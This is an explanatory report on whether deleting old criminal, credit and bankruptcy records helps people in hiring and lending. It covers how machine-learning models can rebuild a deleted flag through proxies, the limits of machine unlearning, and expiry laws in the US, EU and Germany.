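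To test whether clearing the record reversed the fall, Agan and colleagues drew a line through employment in years four and five and extended it to year seven. If β(t) is the share with wages in year t minus the share in year five, then

effect = β(7) + 2·β(4).

In year seven, employment was 0.2 percentage points below the trend line for people with misdemeanor charges but no conviction, and 0.1 points above it for people with felony charges but no conviction. For people with convictions in Maryland, it was 0.3 points below. None of these gaps is reliably different from zero, and any gain for the misdemeanor group was at most a few tenths of a point. The trend line may forecast poorly because it rests on only two years of data, but Maryland also showed no improvement over states that keep reporting old convictions.

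Work through online platforms, mostly driving for ride-hailing apps, was an exception. The share of people doing it rose by 0.4 percentage points in the year after the seven-year mark, from a base of 0.3 percent. The rise came from people with convictions, and it was about as large in states that allow companies to report old convictions as in Maryland, so the law cannot explain it. Agan and colleagues suggest that the platforms themselves disregard some convictions after seven years.

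Pennsylvania's Clean Slate Law provides a test on younger records. Between June 2019 and June 2020, the state automatically sealed charges that had not led to convictions, unless the person owed court fines or fees. Agan and colleagues compared 32,677 people whose records the state sealed with 13,221 who still owed money. The charges were about five years old on average, and the newest were about 18 months old. Employment rose 0.4 percentage points more in the first group, from a base of about 81 percent, but the difference could be due to chance. The pandemic began during the sealing, so the result is limited evidence about normal years. There were weak signs that sealing records earlier helped Black defendants.

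### Why clearing an old record changes so little

Employers care less about older criminal records. Agan and colleagues asked 505 people with hiring experience whether they would hire a well-qualified candidate with a given record.

| Would hire if the record was | 1–3 years old | 4–7 years old | 8–10 years old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdemeanor drug charge, no conviction | 60% | 83% | 89% |
| Misdemeanor drug conviction | 42% | 75% | 90% |
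| Felony theft charge, no conviction | 42% | 77% | 90% |
| Felony theft conviction | 14% | 51% | 76% |

These answers are about hypothetical candidates, and real employers may be stricter. If the answers are roughly right, a seven-year rule hides records only after many employers have stopped objecting to them.

But if employers forgive old records, people should recover over time, and many did not. Agan and colleagues think the record does its damage early, by creating gaps in work history and pushing people into temporary jobs. Removing the record later leaves the gaps in place. The platform result fits this account, since drivers need to pass a background check but do not need a good work history.

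*Understanding Criminal Record Penalties in the Labor Market* compares workers before and after a first conviction and instead attributes most of the gap in earnings and employment to differences that existed before the record. The two explanations can both be partly true, because employment dropped suddenly in the year of the first charge. Under either one, clearing an old record comes too late or doesn't address the cause of the gap.

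### People who ask to have their records cleared

Prescott and Starr (2019), in *Expungement of Criminal Convictions*, found much more hopeful results in Michigan. Within a year, people whose convictions were expunged (removed from public view) earned over 22 percent more than their earlier earnings trend predicted. Most of the gain came from unemployed people finding jobs and people with little work finding more. People who received expungements also had very low rates of later crime. But only 6.5 percent of eligible people obtained an expungement within five years of qualifying.

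People who apply to have their criminal records reduced may already be looking for better work, and a California law let economists test this. Proposition 47 turned some past felonies into misdemeanors, and public defenders filed for many of the reductions in a nearly random order, without asking the people affected. Agan, Garin and colleagues (2023), in *Labor Market Impacts of Reducing Felony Convictions*, found labor market gains among people who had probably requested the change and none among the others. Telling a random subset of the others that their records had changed made no difference.

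The Cato Institute's *Labor Market Impacts of Reducing Felony Convictions*, a brief by the same economists, reports that employment among likely applicants was already rising before the reduction, and that these people's gains were similar to those in earlier studies of people who applied. The Michigan figure therefore probably combines the effect of expungement with the effect of deciding to look for better work. The comparison is imperfect because California reduced the severity of convictions, while Michigan hid them. Brookings' *Clean slate laws boost the economy and public safety* (2026) credits state sealing laws with improving employment, but the studies of automatic clearing do not support that claim for the average person.

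The studies differ in the age of the records and in who qualified.

| Measure | Record | Age when hidden | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban the box | Any conviction | Any age | Every applicant, until a later check |
| Federal seven-year limit | Charge without a conviction | 7 years | Everyone, for jobs under $75,000 |
| Maryland limit | Conviction | 7 years | Everyone, for jobs under $20,000 |
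| Pennsylvania sealing | Charge without a conviction | About 5 years on average | Everyone without unpaid fines or fees |
| Michigan expungement | Conviction | After the person becomes eligible | Successful applicants |

### Bans on employer credit checks

Several American states have stopped most employers from using credit reports to screen applicants. *Deleting a Signal* (Bartik and Nelson, 2025) found that the bans lowered the rate at which Black job-seekers found jobs by 3 percentage points. Supporters had expected the bans to help Black applicants, who have lower credit scores on average. Black workers hired under a ban were also more likely to lose their jobs involuntarily, by 4 points in a working-paper version of the study, which suggests that employers were making worse matches.

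Bartik and Nelson argue that a ban hurts the groups for whom the banned information is most precise compared with the alternatives, even if those groups have worse records on average. Suppose half the people in each of two groups are good workers, and an employer hires anyone who seems at least 65 percent likely to be one. A credit check correctly classifies 70 percent of people in each group, while an interview correctly classifies 80 percent in group A but only 60 percent in group B.

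Of 100 people in group B, 50 do well in the interview, and 30 of those 50 are good workers. That 60 percent is too low for the employer to hire any of them on the interview alone. With a credit check, the employer finds that 27 of the 50 have good reports, and it hires all 27 because 21 of them, or 78 percent, are good workers. In group A, 50 people do well in the interview and 40 of them are good workers, so the employer hires all 50 without a credit check. With the check, it hires only the 31 who pass both. Banning credit checks raises hiring from 31 to 50 in group A and cuts it from 27 to zero in group B, although both groups are equally able and have equally good credit.

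The example exaggerates the size of the effect but follows the same logic as Bartik and Nelson, who estimate that credit checks helped Black applicants because interviews and other screening tools are noisier for them.

Employers can also replace the lost information. *No More Credit Score* (Shoag, 2016) found that credit-check bans raised employment among residents of areas with the lowest credit scores, while employers began asking for more education and experience. Black workers did relatively worse. A Cato Institute brief on the research, which used 74 million job postings, reports that the gains in areas with average scores below 620 came with relative losses in areas with scores between 630 and 650. As in Chile, the people who lost had similar credit to those who gained. These are averages for areas, so they do not show which individuals gained.

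Dobbie and colleagues found that losing a seven-year-old bankruptcy flag hardly changed employment. This does not contradict Bartik and Nelson's findings on credit-check bans, because a ban also hides recent missed payments and, just as important, the good reports that some applicants could have shown.

### Banning a kind of record and letting old ones expire

Under an expiry rule such as a seven-year limit on convictions, an employer who sees an empty report still knows that the applicant has no recent conviction, whereas ban the box keeps the employer from learning anything about convictions until later in the hiring process. Black men without convictions lost callbacks because they could no longer show their clean records at the first stage, so the experiment is a poor guide to how a seven-year limit would affect them. An expiry rule still makes people with old convictions look the same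 as people with none, but the survey answers suggest that employers worry much less about that difference.

As with credit, much of the harm from hiding a record falls on people who don't have one. This happens in two ways. The employers in Agan and Starr's study seem to have guessed wrongly, a mistake that a model trained on accurate data might avoid. Bartik and Nelson's mechanism doesn't depend on a mistake, so it would also apply to an accurate model.

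The size of the gain from removing credit flags does not carry over to criminal records. Removing a flag raises a credit score directly, but an employer also looks at work history, which still shows the damage from a criminal charge. An expiry rule probably helps a person most when the decision rests almost entirely on the record, as with platform work, or when the person has few other qualifications, like the less-educated Swedes who found work after their flags were removed.

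The right retention period may also differ between kinds of record. Agan and colleagues found that people in the Texas county who were six years past their last charge or conviction were no more likely to commit a crime than a random member of the population. A seven-year-old bankruptcy, by contrast, still predicts late payments. Agan and colleagues suggest hiding criminal records much sooner, before gaps in a work history build up. But in the Texas data, a recent record strongly predicts another criminal event within five years, even if the charge did not lead to a conviction. Hiding records that early would therefore deprive employers of more information than hiding old ones, and no study here measures whether the gains would be worth it.

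## Can a machine-learning system be made to forget an old record?

A credit bureau can hide an old bankruptcy from lenders overnight, but it is harder to make a machine-learning system treat the person as if the bankruptcy had never happened. When a lender refits its model without the flag, the model gives more weight to other variables correlated with the flag, so part of the penalty returns. Computer scientists have methods for removing a person's case from a trained model, but tests published in 2025 and 2026 often find traces of the removed data. Even complete removal would hardly change how the model treats that person.

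### Where an old record can act

Ruth Dolan's bankruptcy left her credit reports in January 2026, but it can still affect decisions about her from other places.

| Place | Ruth's bankruptcy there | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Input at the moment of decision | The flag in the credit report that a lender orders | The ten-year expiry rule |
| Feature or score computed earlier | A score that a lender saved in 2025 | Computing it again |
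| Training data | Her case among those a scoring model learned from | Refitting the model, or machine unlearning |
| The firm's own files | Her card company's record of its loss | The firm's choice, or a law that covers its files |
| Outside sources | The bankruptcy court's records | A decision by whoever runs the source |

A record can survive inside a feature because many features combine several entries. A lender that drops medical debts as a separate variable but keeps using an older score that counts all collections together still relies on them. The income figures in the data that Duarte and colleagues used are the bureau's estimates from the credit file. If a negative flag affects an estimate, the effect remains until the bureau recalculates the estimate.

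Organisations usually keep data for training models longer than they use it to make decisions about people. Under TransUnion's UK retention schedule (2023), the bureau keeps the record of a loan or card for ten years after it closes or defaults. It uses the most recent six years for "live decision-making" and the other four for profiling and statistical analysis. It also keeps a copy without names and addresses for 30 years for historical analysis. Experian's *data retention* notice likewise allows British bureaus to archive files for research and development beyond the normal periods. A default can therefore influence models long after the six years in which it counts against the borrower.

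An expiry rule for credit bureaus does not cover the data that firms keep in their own files. Guttman-Kenney and Shahidinejad report that none of the six largest American card lenders tells the bureaus how much its customers actually pay, and none plans to do so voluntarily.

Outside sources can keep a record after a credit bureau deletes it. The American bureaus took civil judgments from court filings, and when they removed the judgments in 2017, the filings stayed with the courts. In state court data, Agan and colleagues found criminal charges that were too old for a background-check company to report. If an AI agent can search outside sources during a decision, it may still find an old record after the bureau has deleted it and the model has been refitted.

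### Data that outlive their purpose

The economist Catherine Tucker (2019) explains in *Privacy, Algorithms, and Artificial Intelligence* that so many copies survive because deleting digital data completely takes resources, time and care, while keeping them costs almost nothing. Paper records are fairly easy to destroy. In *The Economics of Privacy*, Tucker puts the price of storing a gigabyte at $19.70 in 2001 and $0.0023 in 2022, a fall by a factor of more than 8,000.

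Cheap storage makes it hard to know what data will eventually be used for. Tucker argues that people often can't foresee what a firm will do with their data, because the firm can reuse the data indefinitely and combine them with other data that did not exist when the person created them. Economic models of privacy usually assume that people consider those uses when they decide whether to reveal something. In one study that Tucker cites, liking curly fries on Facebook was among the best predictors of high intelligence. People who clicked the button could not have expected an employer to use their like for screening.

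Old facts can also affect a new prediction without anyone storing them. Miller and Tucker ran advertisements for a federal careers programme for a week, aimed at people whom an advertising algorithm had classed by ethnic affinity. Compared with census figures, the algorithm found too many Black people in states that had allowed slavery or had restricted Black voting. It inferred ethnicity from people's taste in music, television and celebrities. Poorer people are more likely to express these tastes on social media, and Black residents of those states are more likely to be poor, so a history of discrimination affected the predictions through data about entertainment. The pattern fits this explanation, although the test did not measure individual incomes.

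Stored data can lose its usefulness. When the European Union limited how long search engines could keep users' queries, Chiou and Tucker found no sign that results got worse, judging by how often people had to search again. Many searches concern recent events, so old queries help little. Genetic data stays useful because it hardly changes over a lifetime, and old defaults fall between the two.

### How a refitted model brings back a deleted flag

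Suppose a lender has 1,000 borrowers, 100 of whom have an old default. Of these 100, 20 percent will default on a new loan, compared with 5 percent of the other 900. Earlier lenders saw the old defaults and cut their card limits, so 80 of the 100 have a low limit, compared with 180 of the 900. Among people with the same default history, the card limit makes no difference to risk.

While the model can see the flag, it forecasts 20 percent for people with an old default and 5 percent for everyone else, and it gives the card limit no weight. Then a rule removes the flag and the lender fits the model again. The training data still show who defaulted on the new loans, but now the model can separate borrowers only by card limit. The default rates in the two groups are

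low limit: (0.20 × 80 + 0.05 × 180) / 260 ≈ 9.6 percent,

high limit: (0.20 × 20 + 0.05 × 720) / 740 ≈ 5.4 percent.

The model now adds 4.2 percentage points of risk for a low limit, where it used to add nothing. In general, for a yes-or-no proxy,

new weight = old weight + flag's weight × (share flagged among people with the proxy − share flagged among people without it).

In the example this is 0 + 15 × (0.308 − 0.027) = 4.2 points. Ordinary fitting produces this even if nobody at the lender intends it.

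The result helps some former defaulters much more than others. The forecast for the 20 with a high limit falls from 20 to 5.4 percent, while the 80 with a low limit still have a forecast of 9.6 percent. The forecast for the 180 people who have a low limit but never defaulted almost doubles.

When a lender removes an obvious proxy, the remaining data may still reveal the same information. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), a study of data bias, gives examples in which a single feature, such as the name on a résumé, reveals a person's gender. In other examples, only a combination of features reveals it, as with a browsing history.

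### Why richer data weaken a deletion

Suppose the lender buys more data, such as rent payments and utility bills. Of the 100 people with an old default, 95 show a certain pattern in these data, compared with 18 of the other 900. The table compares this lender with the one that sees only card limits and with one whose data contain no trace of the default.

| What the other data reveal | Average forecast, former defaulters | Average forecast, others | Penalty that survives | Flag's accuracy lost |
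|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.5% | 6.5% | 0% | 100% |
| Card limit | 8.8% | 6.2% | 17% | 83% |
| Richer data | 17.0% | 5.3% | 78% | 22% |

The "penalty" is the 15-point gap in forecasts between the two groups while the flag was visible. The last column gives the share of the flag's improvement in squared error that disappears when the flag is removed.

The last two columns add up to 100 percent for a reason. Let b be the number of points the flag adds to a person's risk, v the variance of the flag across borrowers, and s the share of that variance that the other variables can explain. If the flag adds the same number of points for everyone and the model fits the data fully, then

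surviving penalty = s × b,

lost accuracy = (1 − s) × b² × v.

As the other data improve, s rises, so the lender loses less accuracy and the former defaulter keeps more of the penalty. If a lender reports that it can obey an expiry rule with almost no loss of accuracy, the rule may have changed little about its decisions, or the record may never have added much to the prediction, as with small medical debts.

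American credit files have gained new kinds of data while losing others. *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* notes that Experian bought a rental-payment bureau in 2010 and a bureau covering small-dollar and car-title loans in 2017. In 2019 Experian began letting people add their utility and phone bills. FICO forecast only a "modest decline in risk prediction" from the 2017 removal of judgments and liens.

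Better models can have the same effect as richer data because they extract more from whatever remains in a file. This can help some borrowers. In *Credit Scores*, Albanesi and Vamossy (2024) found that a machine-learning model predicted default better than a widely used credit score, with gains for young, low-income and minority borrowers because it handled poor-quality data better. The model also raised these groups' standing relative to other borrowers.

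### How much the rest of a file gives away

One way to measure s is to delete a variable and train a second model to predict it from the remaining data. *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari, 2026) did this with gender in the records of 30,000 Taiwanese card clients. The study tested logistic regression and XGBoost, three ways of balancing the data, and files with and without personal details such as age and marital status. The best version predicted gender with an AUC of 0.65. Age and marital status were the strongest predictors overall, and credit limit and the latest bill were the strongest among the financial variables.

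Navya and colleagues conclude that removing gender is a fundamentally flawed strategy, but their AUC of 0.65 doesn't support a claim that strong. A yes-or-no proxy that applied to 65 percent of women and 35 percent of men would have the same AUC. With equal numbers of men and women, s would be 0.09, so the proxy would restore only about 9 percent of any direct penalty. A lender with more data could recover more. An old default also differs from gender because past lenders have already used it to set the person's limits and interest rates.

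The usual checks can miss strong proxies that apply to few people. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), a paper on detecting proxies, gives an example from American census data. On a standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another on average, birth in the United States is more closely linked to being Asian than birth in China, India or Vietnam is. Each foreign birthplace is a much clearer sign that someone is Asian, but applies to too few people to affect the average much. Old bankruptcies are rare too, so a lender that checks only average correlations could overlook the variables that best identify people who once went bankrupt.

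*Credit Reporting Relief from Natural Disasters* (Guttman-Kenney, 2025) provides the best evidence on negative flags. It uses the TransUnion files of 23.3 million Americans in October 2017 to predict who would fall at least 90 days behind on a further account over the next two years. One model used seven years of missed payments plus 171 other variables, including balances, card limits and whether the person had been bankrupt. A second model used only those 171 variables. Leaving out the missed payments cut the AUC from 0.890 to 0.881, a loss of about 2 percent of the first model's advantage over guessing.

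Hiding only part of the record reduced predictive accuracy less. Guttman-Kenney simulated a rule that hides missed payments arising around natural disasters, even after the disaster has passed. Covering three, six or twelve months after each disaster hid 10, 19 or 33 percent of all missed payments and reduced the AUC by 0.2, 0.3 or 0.5 percent, respectively. People whose missed payments were hidden generally got better scores and lower estimated interest rates, so the other 171 variables did not restore the whole penalty. Other borrowers got higher rates as a result.

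These small losses in accuracy may understate how useful records of missed payments are to a lender. The outcome counts only accounts that were in good standing in October 2017, so it leaves out defaults that were already under way, which past missed payments would predict best. Individual forecasts can also change a lot when average accuracy falls only slightly, as in Chile.

An attempt to hide a record can create a new proxy. After a hurricane or wildfire, American lenders may add a code to an account to show that a disaster has affected the customer. While the code is there, the VantageScore formula ignores missed payments on that account. The code does not affect FICO scores, but any lender that reads the file can see it. About 68 million people had such a code at some point between 2015 and 2024. Guttman-Kenney compared similar people in the same small areas whose codes first appeared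 a month apart. The code raised VantageScores by 1.5 points on average, but new accounts fell by 14 percent, apparently because some lenders treat the code as a bad sign. An "entry removed" note left in place of an expired record could have the same effect.

### Why old cases may belong in the training data

A lender can prevent the shift to proxies, but it needs the old defaults to do so. In the card limit example, the lender could leave the flag in the training data, so that the model again gives the card limit no weight. When it scores new applicants, it could then enter the same value of the flag for everyone, such as the average of 0.1. Every forecast becomes

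5 + 0.1 × 15 = 6.5 percent.

Former defaulters then gain the full benefit of forgetting, and the lender loses all the accuracy the flag provided. If a rule also required the lender to erase old defaults from its training data, the lender could neither make this repair nor check whether its model was penalizing former defaulters through other variables. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* tests less drastic repairs, which adjust a proxy instead of deleting it, and finds that they weaken the proxy while keeping most of the accuracy it adds.

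Lenders also need old cases because defaults take time to happen. To learn how a six-year-old default affects repayment over the next two years, a lender needs records that are at least eight years old. A rule that erased every default from training data after six years would make that impossible, even though lenders could still legally use a six-year-old default as an input. Lenders also need cases from recessions. In 2015, a lender that kept only the previous three years of cases had no American recession in its data.

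Credit models lose accuracy as their training data gets older. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, studied 1.35 million loans made between 2007 and 2018. They trained a model on the loans made before 2010, then used it to rank borrowers from each later year.

| How the lender maintained the model, 2010 to 2018 | Average AUC |
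|---|---|
| Never changed it | 0.608 |
| Adjusted its probabilities every year without refitting it | 0.608 |
| Refitted it once and adjusted its probabilities twice | 0.641 |
| Refitted it every year on the previous three years of loans | 0.661 |

Adjusting the probabilities makes forecasts match recent default rates but leaves the ranking of borrowers almost unchanged, so it barely changes the AUC. The 0.053 AUC gap between the oldest and newest models is more than five times the effect Guttman-Kenney found from hiding all missed payments. The two studies use different data and outcomes, so the comparison is rough.

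Rahman and Tabassum probably overstate the gain from newer data. Their 2015 model learned from loans made up to the end of 2014, but a lender in early 2015 would not yet have known which of the latest loans would fail. The model they never updated learned from only two and a half years of lending around a financial crisis, so part of its weakness may come from those unusual years rather than its age. They also did not test a model trained on recent and older loans together. Their results show that a lender should keep adding new cases, but they don't show that it can safely discard old ones.

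*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) reports that a fraud-detection model that nobody updated lost about a quarter of its F1 score over four periods. Refitting improved the scores by 6 to 10 percent in each period but did not stop the decline.

### What machine unlearning does

Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen training cases from a model that has already learned from them. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, traces the field to privacy laws that let people ask firms to delete their data. Deleting a row from a dataset is easy, but the model's parameters still reflect that row. Let D be the training data, S the cases to remove and A the training procedure. The goal is the model

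A(D without S),

which is the model that would have resulted if the cases had never been there.

Exact retraining means training the model again from scratch without the removed cases. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) describes a model retrained in this way as the usual gold standard. A firm can reduce the amount of retraining by splitting its data in advance. For example, it might divide 24,000 cases into 20 groups, fit a separate model to each and average their forecasts. To remove one person, it refits only the model for that person's group, using about 1,200 cases. However, each model learns from less data.

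Approximate methods adjust the existing model to bring it closer to one retrained without the old record. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes two main approaches. One changes selected parameters. The other, distillation, trains a model to imitate another model's outputs, except on the cases to forget.

Approximate methods of forgetting save time but leave errors. *Efficient Machine Unlearning via Influence Approximation* (2025) tested three existing methods of removing the influence of 5 percent of the training cases from a small neural network trained on purchase records. They took between 2 and 32 percent of the time needed for full retraining. Their unlearning errors ranged from 7.9 to 24.3, on a scale where retraining scores zero, and the fastest of the three had the smallest error. *Beyond Uniform Deletion* (2025) reports that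 unlearning often makes a model less accurate overall, because some of the removed cases had been useful in training it.

For ordinary credit models, exact retraining is often practical. *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026), a study of certified deletion, fits a six-parameter logistic regression to 24,000 people in the Taiwanese card data. Its method adds random noise to the parameters, which limits what anyone can infer about the removed people, and allows up to 16 deletions. A computer can refit a model that small from scratch almost instantly. The limit of 16 is also low for an expiry rule. About 800,000 Americans lose a bankruptcy flag each year, or roughly one in 300 people with a credit file. At that rate, a dataset of 24,000 people would need about 80 deletions a year and would reach the limit in ten weeks.

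Many modern credit models are tree ensembles such as XGBoost, and *FUTURE* (2025) offers an unlearning method for them. In lending, however, the main cost of refitting may be checking and approving the new model. Rahman and Tabassum did not measure the cost of refitting but assume it is five times that of adjusting probabilities, partly because risk committees may have to approve new cutoffs.

Unlearning would do little for Ruth even if it worked perfectly. Suppose her case is one of 100 with an old default in a lender's training data, and she is one of the 20 who defaulted again. Without her, the model estimates the risk for people with an old default as

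19 / 99 ≈ 19.2 percent,

instead of 20 percent. If the lender can still see her flag, she still gets a forecast of about 19 percent. Unlearning protects people who do not want a model to reveal that their data helped to train it. An expiry rule is meant to change how a firm treats the person, so it has to remove the flag as an input and deal with the proxies.

### How far the information is gone

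Testers usually check how well the model predicts the removed cases and whether they can tell that those cases were in the training data. A model often makes more confident predictions about cases it was trained on than about new ones, and a membership inference attack uses this difference to guess whether a person's data was in the training set. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025), a paper on inference attacks, points out that approximate methods often give no formal guarantee, so the evidence that they work depends on the strength of the attacks used to test them.

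A model can pass these tests and still hold traces of the removed data. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) compared the internals of unlearned models with those of a group of models retrained without the data. Retrained models differ from one another by chance, which gives a measure of normal variation. In many cases, the unlearned models differed from the retrained ones by more than this, although their outputs looked as if they had forgotten. The traces also created a risk that someone could recover the information by training the model a little further. This pattern held across several methods, datasets and models.

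*On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* argues that the range of outputs a tester can observe limits the share of deletions the tester can reliably detect. An outside auditor who sees only whether a lender approved or refused each applicant would have very little evidence of whether the lender's system had forgotten a record.

Large language models are harder still to test because the same fact can come out in many ways. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026), a critique of current benchmarks, notes that these models may still reveal information in another language, through images or in response to questions designed to extract it. Passing a benchmark therefore does not show that the information cannot be recovered.

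These findings are a poor guide to most credit scoring, because neural networks have many parameters in which traces of a record can remain, whereas a lender can remove a record exactly by refitting a logistic regression without it. The findings matter more if lenders, employers or landlords make decisions with large language models, which are very expensive to retrain. Theory offers little reassurance about those models, since *High-Dimensional Statistics* reports that most proofs cover simple models and that the accuracy of most unlearning methods is poorly understood.

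*Towards Reliable Testing of Machine Unlearning* (Mazhar and Galhotra, 2026) connects these tests to the problem of proxies. Its small demonstrations show that standard checks of which inputs a model relies on can miss influence that passes through a proxy, two effects that cancel out on average, or an effect confined to a small group. The paper proposes tests that trace cause and effect through the proxies. Comparing an unlearned model with a retrained one would not reveal the problem, because the retrained model can use proxies too. The lender in the card limit example had refitted its model from scratch, and the model still rated most former defaulters as riskier than other people.

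## Which expiry rules already apply to automated decisions?

Several laws make old records lapse in decisions about credit, jobs or insurance, but legislators designed most of them for files and reports. American law stops credit bureaus from reporting old bankruptcies and defaults. European data protection law requires every firm to delete personal data it no longer needs. Neither specifies what a lender must do about a model already trained on the deleted records. The newer laws on automated decisions in the European Union, the United Kingdom and California set no date after which a decision must ignore an old default, and some make firms keep data for longer.

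| Rule | What expires | Who must comply | Inputs | Scores | Trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Fair Credit Reporting Act, section 605 | Bankruptcies after 10 years, most other bad items after 7 | Credit bureaus and background-check firms | Yes, in their reports | Not mentioned | No |
| EU storage limitation | Any personal data a firm no longer needs | Every firm that controls the data | Yes | Yes | Only if the model still holds personal data |
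| German bureaus' code of conduct | Paid debts after 3 years or 18 months | Member bureaus | Yes | Yes, at the bureau | Only through storage limitation |
| EU consumer credit directive | Cancer diagnoses, at most 15 years after treatment | Insurers of consumer loans | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| EU AI Act | Sensitive data used to correct bias | Developers of high-risk systems | No | No | The data go, but what the model learned stays |

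### Section 605 covers reports

Section 605 of the Fair Credit Reporting Act (15 U.S.C. § 1681c) forbids a consumer reporting agency to "make any consumer report containing" items past their age limits. An agency is a firm that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people and supplies it to others for a fee, so background-check companies are covered as well as credit bureaus. Section 1681e requires agencies to keep "reasonable procedures" to avoid violating these limits. Section 605 places no duty on the lender or employer who reads the report.

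The list includes a catch-all, "any other adverse item of information" more than seven years old. Read literally, this would cover an old eviction or dismissal as well as a missed payment. Criminal convictions expired seven years after the person's release or parole until Congress exempted them in 1998.

The exemption for well-paid jobs has grown without any vote. In 1996 Congress raised the salary threshold from $20,000 to $75,000 and the threshold for loans and life insurance from $50,000 to $150,000, but it did not link either to inflation. A job that paid $75,000 in 1996 would pay roughly $150,000 today, so many ordinary office jobs now fall outside the rule, and a background-check company may report a 20-year-old bankruptcy on applicants for them.

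Since the 1996 amendments, a creditor cannot restart a debt's reporting period by selling it to a new collector. Under a 2018 amendment, the nationwide bureaus must leave a veteran's medical debt out of credit reports for a year after the treatment and remove it as soon as the veteran has paid or settled it, provided they know it is a veteran's medical debt.

Section 605 is less clear about scores. It limits what a report may contain, and it treats a score as part of a report's contents, because it requires agencies to disclose when the number of inquiries was a key reason for a low score. But it does not address whether a score may depend on a bankruptcy that the report itself may not list. Musto and later economists measured jumps in scores when flags expired, which shows that in practice scores stop counting them. The section does not cover the data developers use to build a scoring formula,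 so a model may learn from bankruptcies of any age.

### Is an AI hiring score a consumer report?

Software that ranks job applicants falls under section 605 only if its output is a consumer report and its maker is a consumer reporting agency. A lawsuit against Eightfold AI, whose software many large employers use, may partly settle whether such software meets those conditions. According to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over 'Hidden' Reports on Job Applicants* (2026), the workers who sued on 20 January 2026 allege that the company compiles data from social media profiles and other online sources and sells rankings to employers such as Microsoft, Chevron and Bayer. Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that the software allegedly labels people as a "team player" or "introvert" before anyone reads their application.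 The workers filed the case, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, in a California state court, and it has since moved to the federal court for the Northern District of California.

Eightfold asked the court in April to dismiss the case. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), the company argues that the Act does not apply to software that analyses what applicants themselves provide, for an employer's internal use. On this view, Eightfold sells a tool and the employer does the evaluating. The plaintiffs describe Eightfold as closer to a background-check company, which gathers facts from elsewhere and sells a judgment about a person. The dispute is therefore partly about where the data come from. Built In, a technology news site, reports that supporters of the suit cite the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's 2024 guidance on background dossiers and algorithmic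 scores in hiring. The Bureau withdrew that guidance in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents.

The complaint concerns disclosure, consent and the chance to correct errors, not old records. But if the court treats the rankings as consumer reports, section 605 would bar Eightfold from including adverse items more than seven years old in a ranking for a job paying less than $75,000. The rule would be awkward to apply because a ranking does not list the information used to produce it. A court would have to decide whether a low rank "contains" an old dismissal that helped to produce it.

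The suit also relies on California's law on investigative consumer reports, according to Holland & Hart's *California's AI Hiring Rules Are Now in Effect*. That law still bars agencies from reporting convictions more than seven years old, so a win under it would protect some applicants more than the federal Act does.

The law on tenant screening is more settled. In October 2023 two federal agencies used the Fair Credit Reporting Act to make TransUnion pay $15 million over inaccurate tenant reports. Because the Act covers these reports, they must leave out old evictions and bankruptcies unless an exemption applies. The Act does not cover a large landlord that trains a model on its own former tenants, just as it does not cover the card company that keeps a record of a bankruptcy involving its own card.

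### Storage limitation in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, closes that gap in principle. Under the storage limitation principle in Article 5, an organisation may keep data in a form that identifies people "for no longer than is necessary" for the purpose of the processing. This rule binds lenders, employers and landlords as well as bureaus, and it covers both a saved score and the entry behind it, because both are personal data.

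As BRANDI's *Newsletter data protection 09/2025* (2025) reports, the Higher Regional Court in Dresden pointed out that the GDPR sets no explicit storage periods and requires only that storage still be necessary. The court then accepted three years for paid debts. Specific periods therefore have to come from regulators, industry codes and judges, country by country and record by record.

Keeping old defaults as training data is harder to justify. Article 5 of the GDPR allows longer storage for research and statistics, subject to safeguards, but under a recital, processing for statistical purposes must not support decisions about any particular person. Credit models exist to support such decisions, so a lender would probably need to argue instead that old cases are still necessary, for example because defaults take years to happen.

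These rules cover a trained model only if it still contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, took the view in December 2024 that authorities must decide this case by case. A logistic regression with a dozen weights, fitted to millions of borrowers, almost certainly reveals nothing about any one of them, but a large neural network might. If it does, the difficulty of machine unlearning becomes a legal problem too.

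### Discharged debts and paid debts in Germany

In Germany, it took a lot of argument to turn "necessary" into a specific time limit. SCHUFA, the country's largest credit bureau, holds data on about 68 million people. When a court discharged someone's remaining debts after insolvency, the public register showed the discharge for six months, but a code of conduct let credit bureaus keep their copy for three years.

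On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that credit bureaus may not keep a record of a person's discharge from debt for longer than the public insolvency register does. The court's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), explains that a discharge is meant to let people "re-enter economic life". After six months the person's interests outweigh the public's interest in the information, so the bureau must delete it.

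In a second SCHUFA case decided the same day, the court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated individual decision if the bureau's clients give the score a determining role in granting credit. The GDPR prohibits such decisions in principle, though national law can provide exceptions. The ruling sets no expiry date, but it extends the rules on automated decisions to the bureau that computes the score. Otherwise, those rules might have applied only to the bank that refuses the loan.

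Debtors soon tried to extend the six-month ruling to ordinary debts. heise online's *Credit data storage* describes a man who paid three bills from 2019 to 2021 late, one of them by 21 months. SCHUFA kept the entries after he paid and told companies that his risk of default was "very critical". The Higher Regional Court in Cologne awarded him €500, reasoning that a private bureau should remove an entry once the debtor pays, as the public register of debtors does.

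The Federal Court of Justice overturned that judgment on 18 December 2025, in case I ZR 97/25. SCHUFA had received these entries from creditors, not from a public register, so keeping them did not undermine any register's deletion date. The court also called the bureaus' current code of conduct a generally appropriate balance. Under the code, a paid debt stays on file for three years after payment, or for 18 months if the person has no other negative entries and paid within 100 days of the creditor's report.

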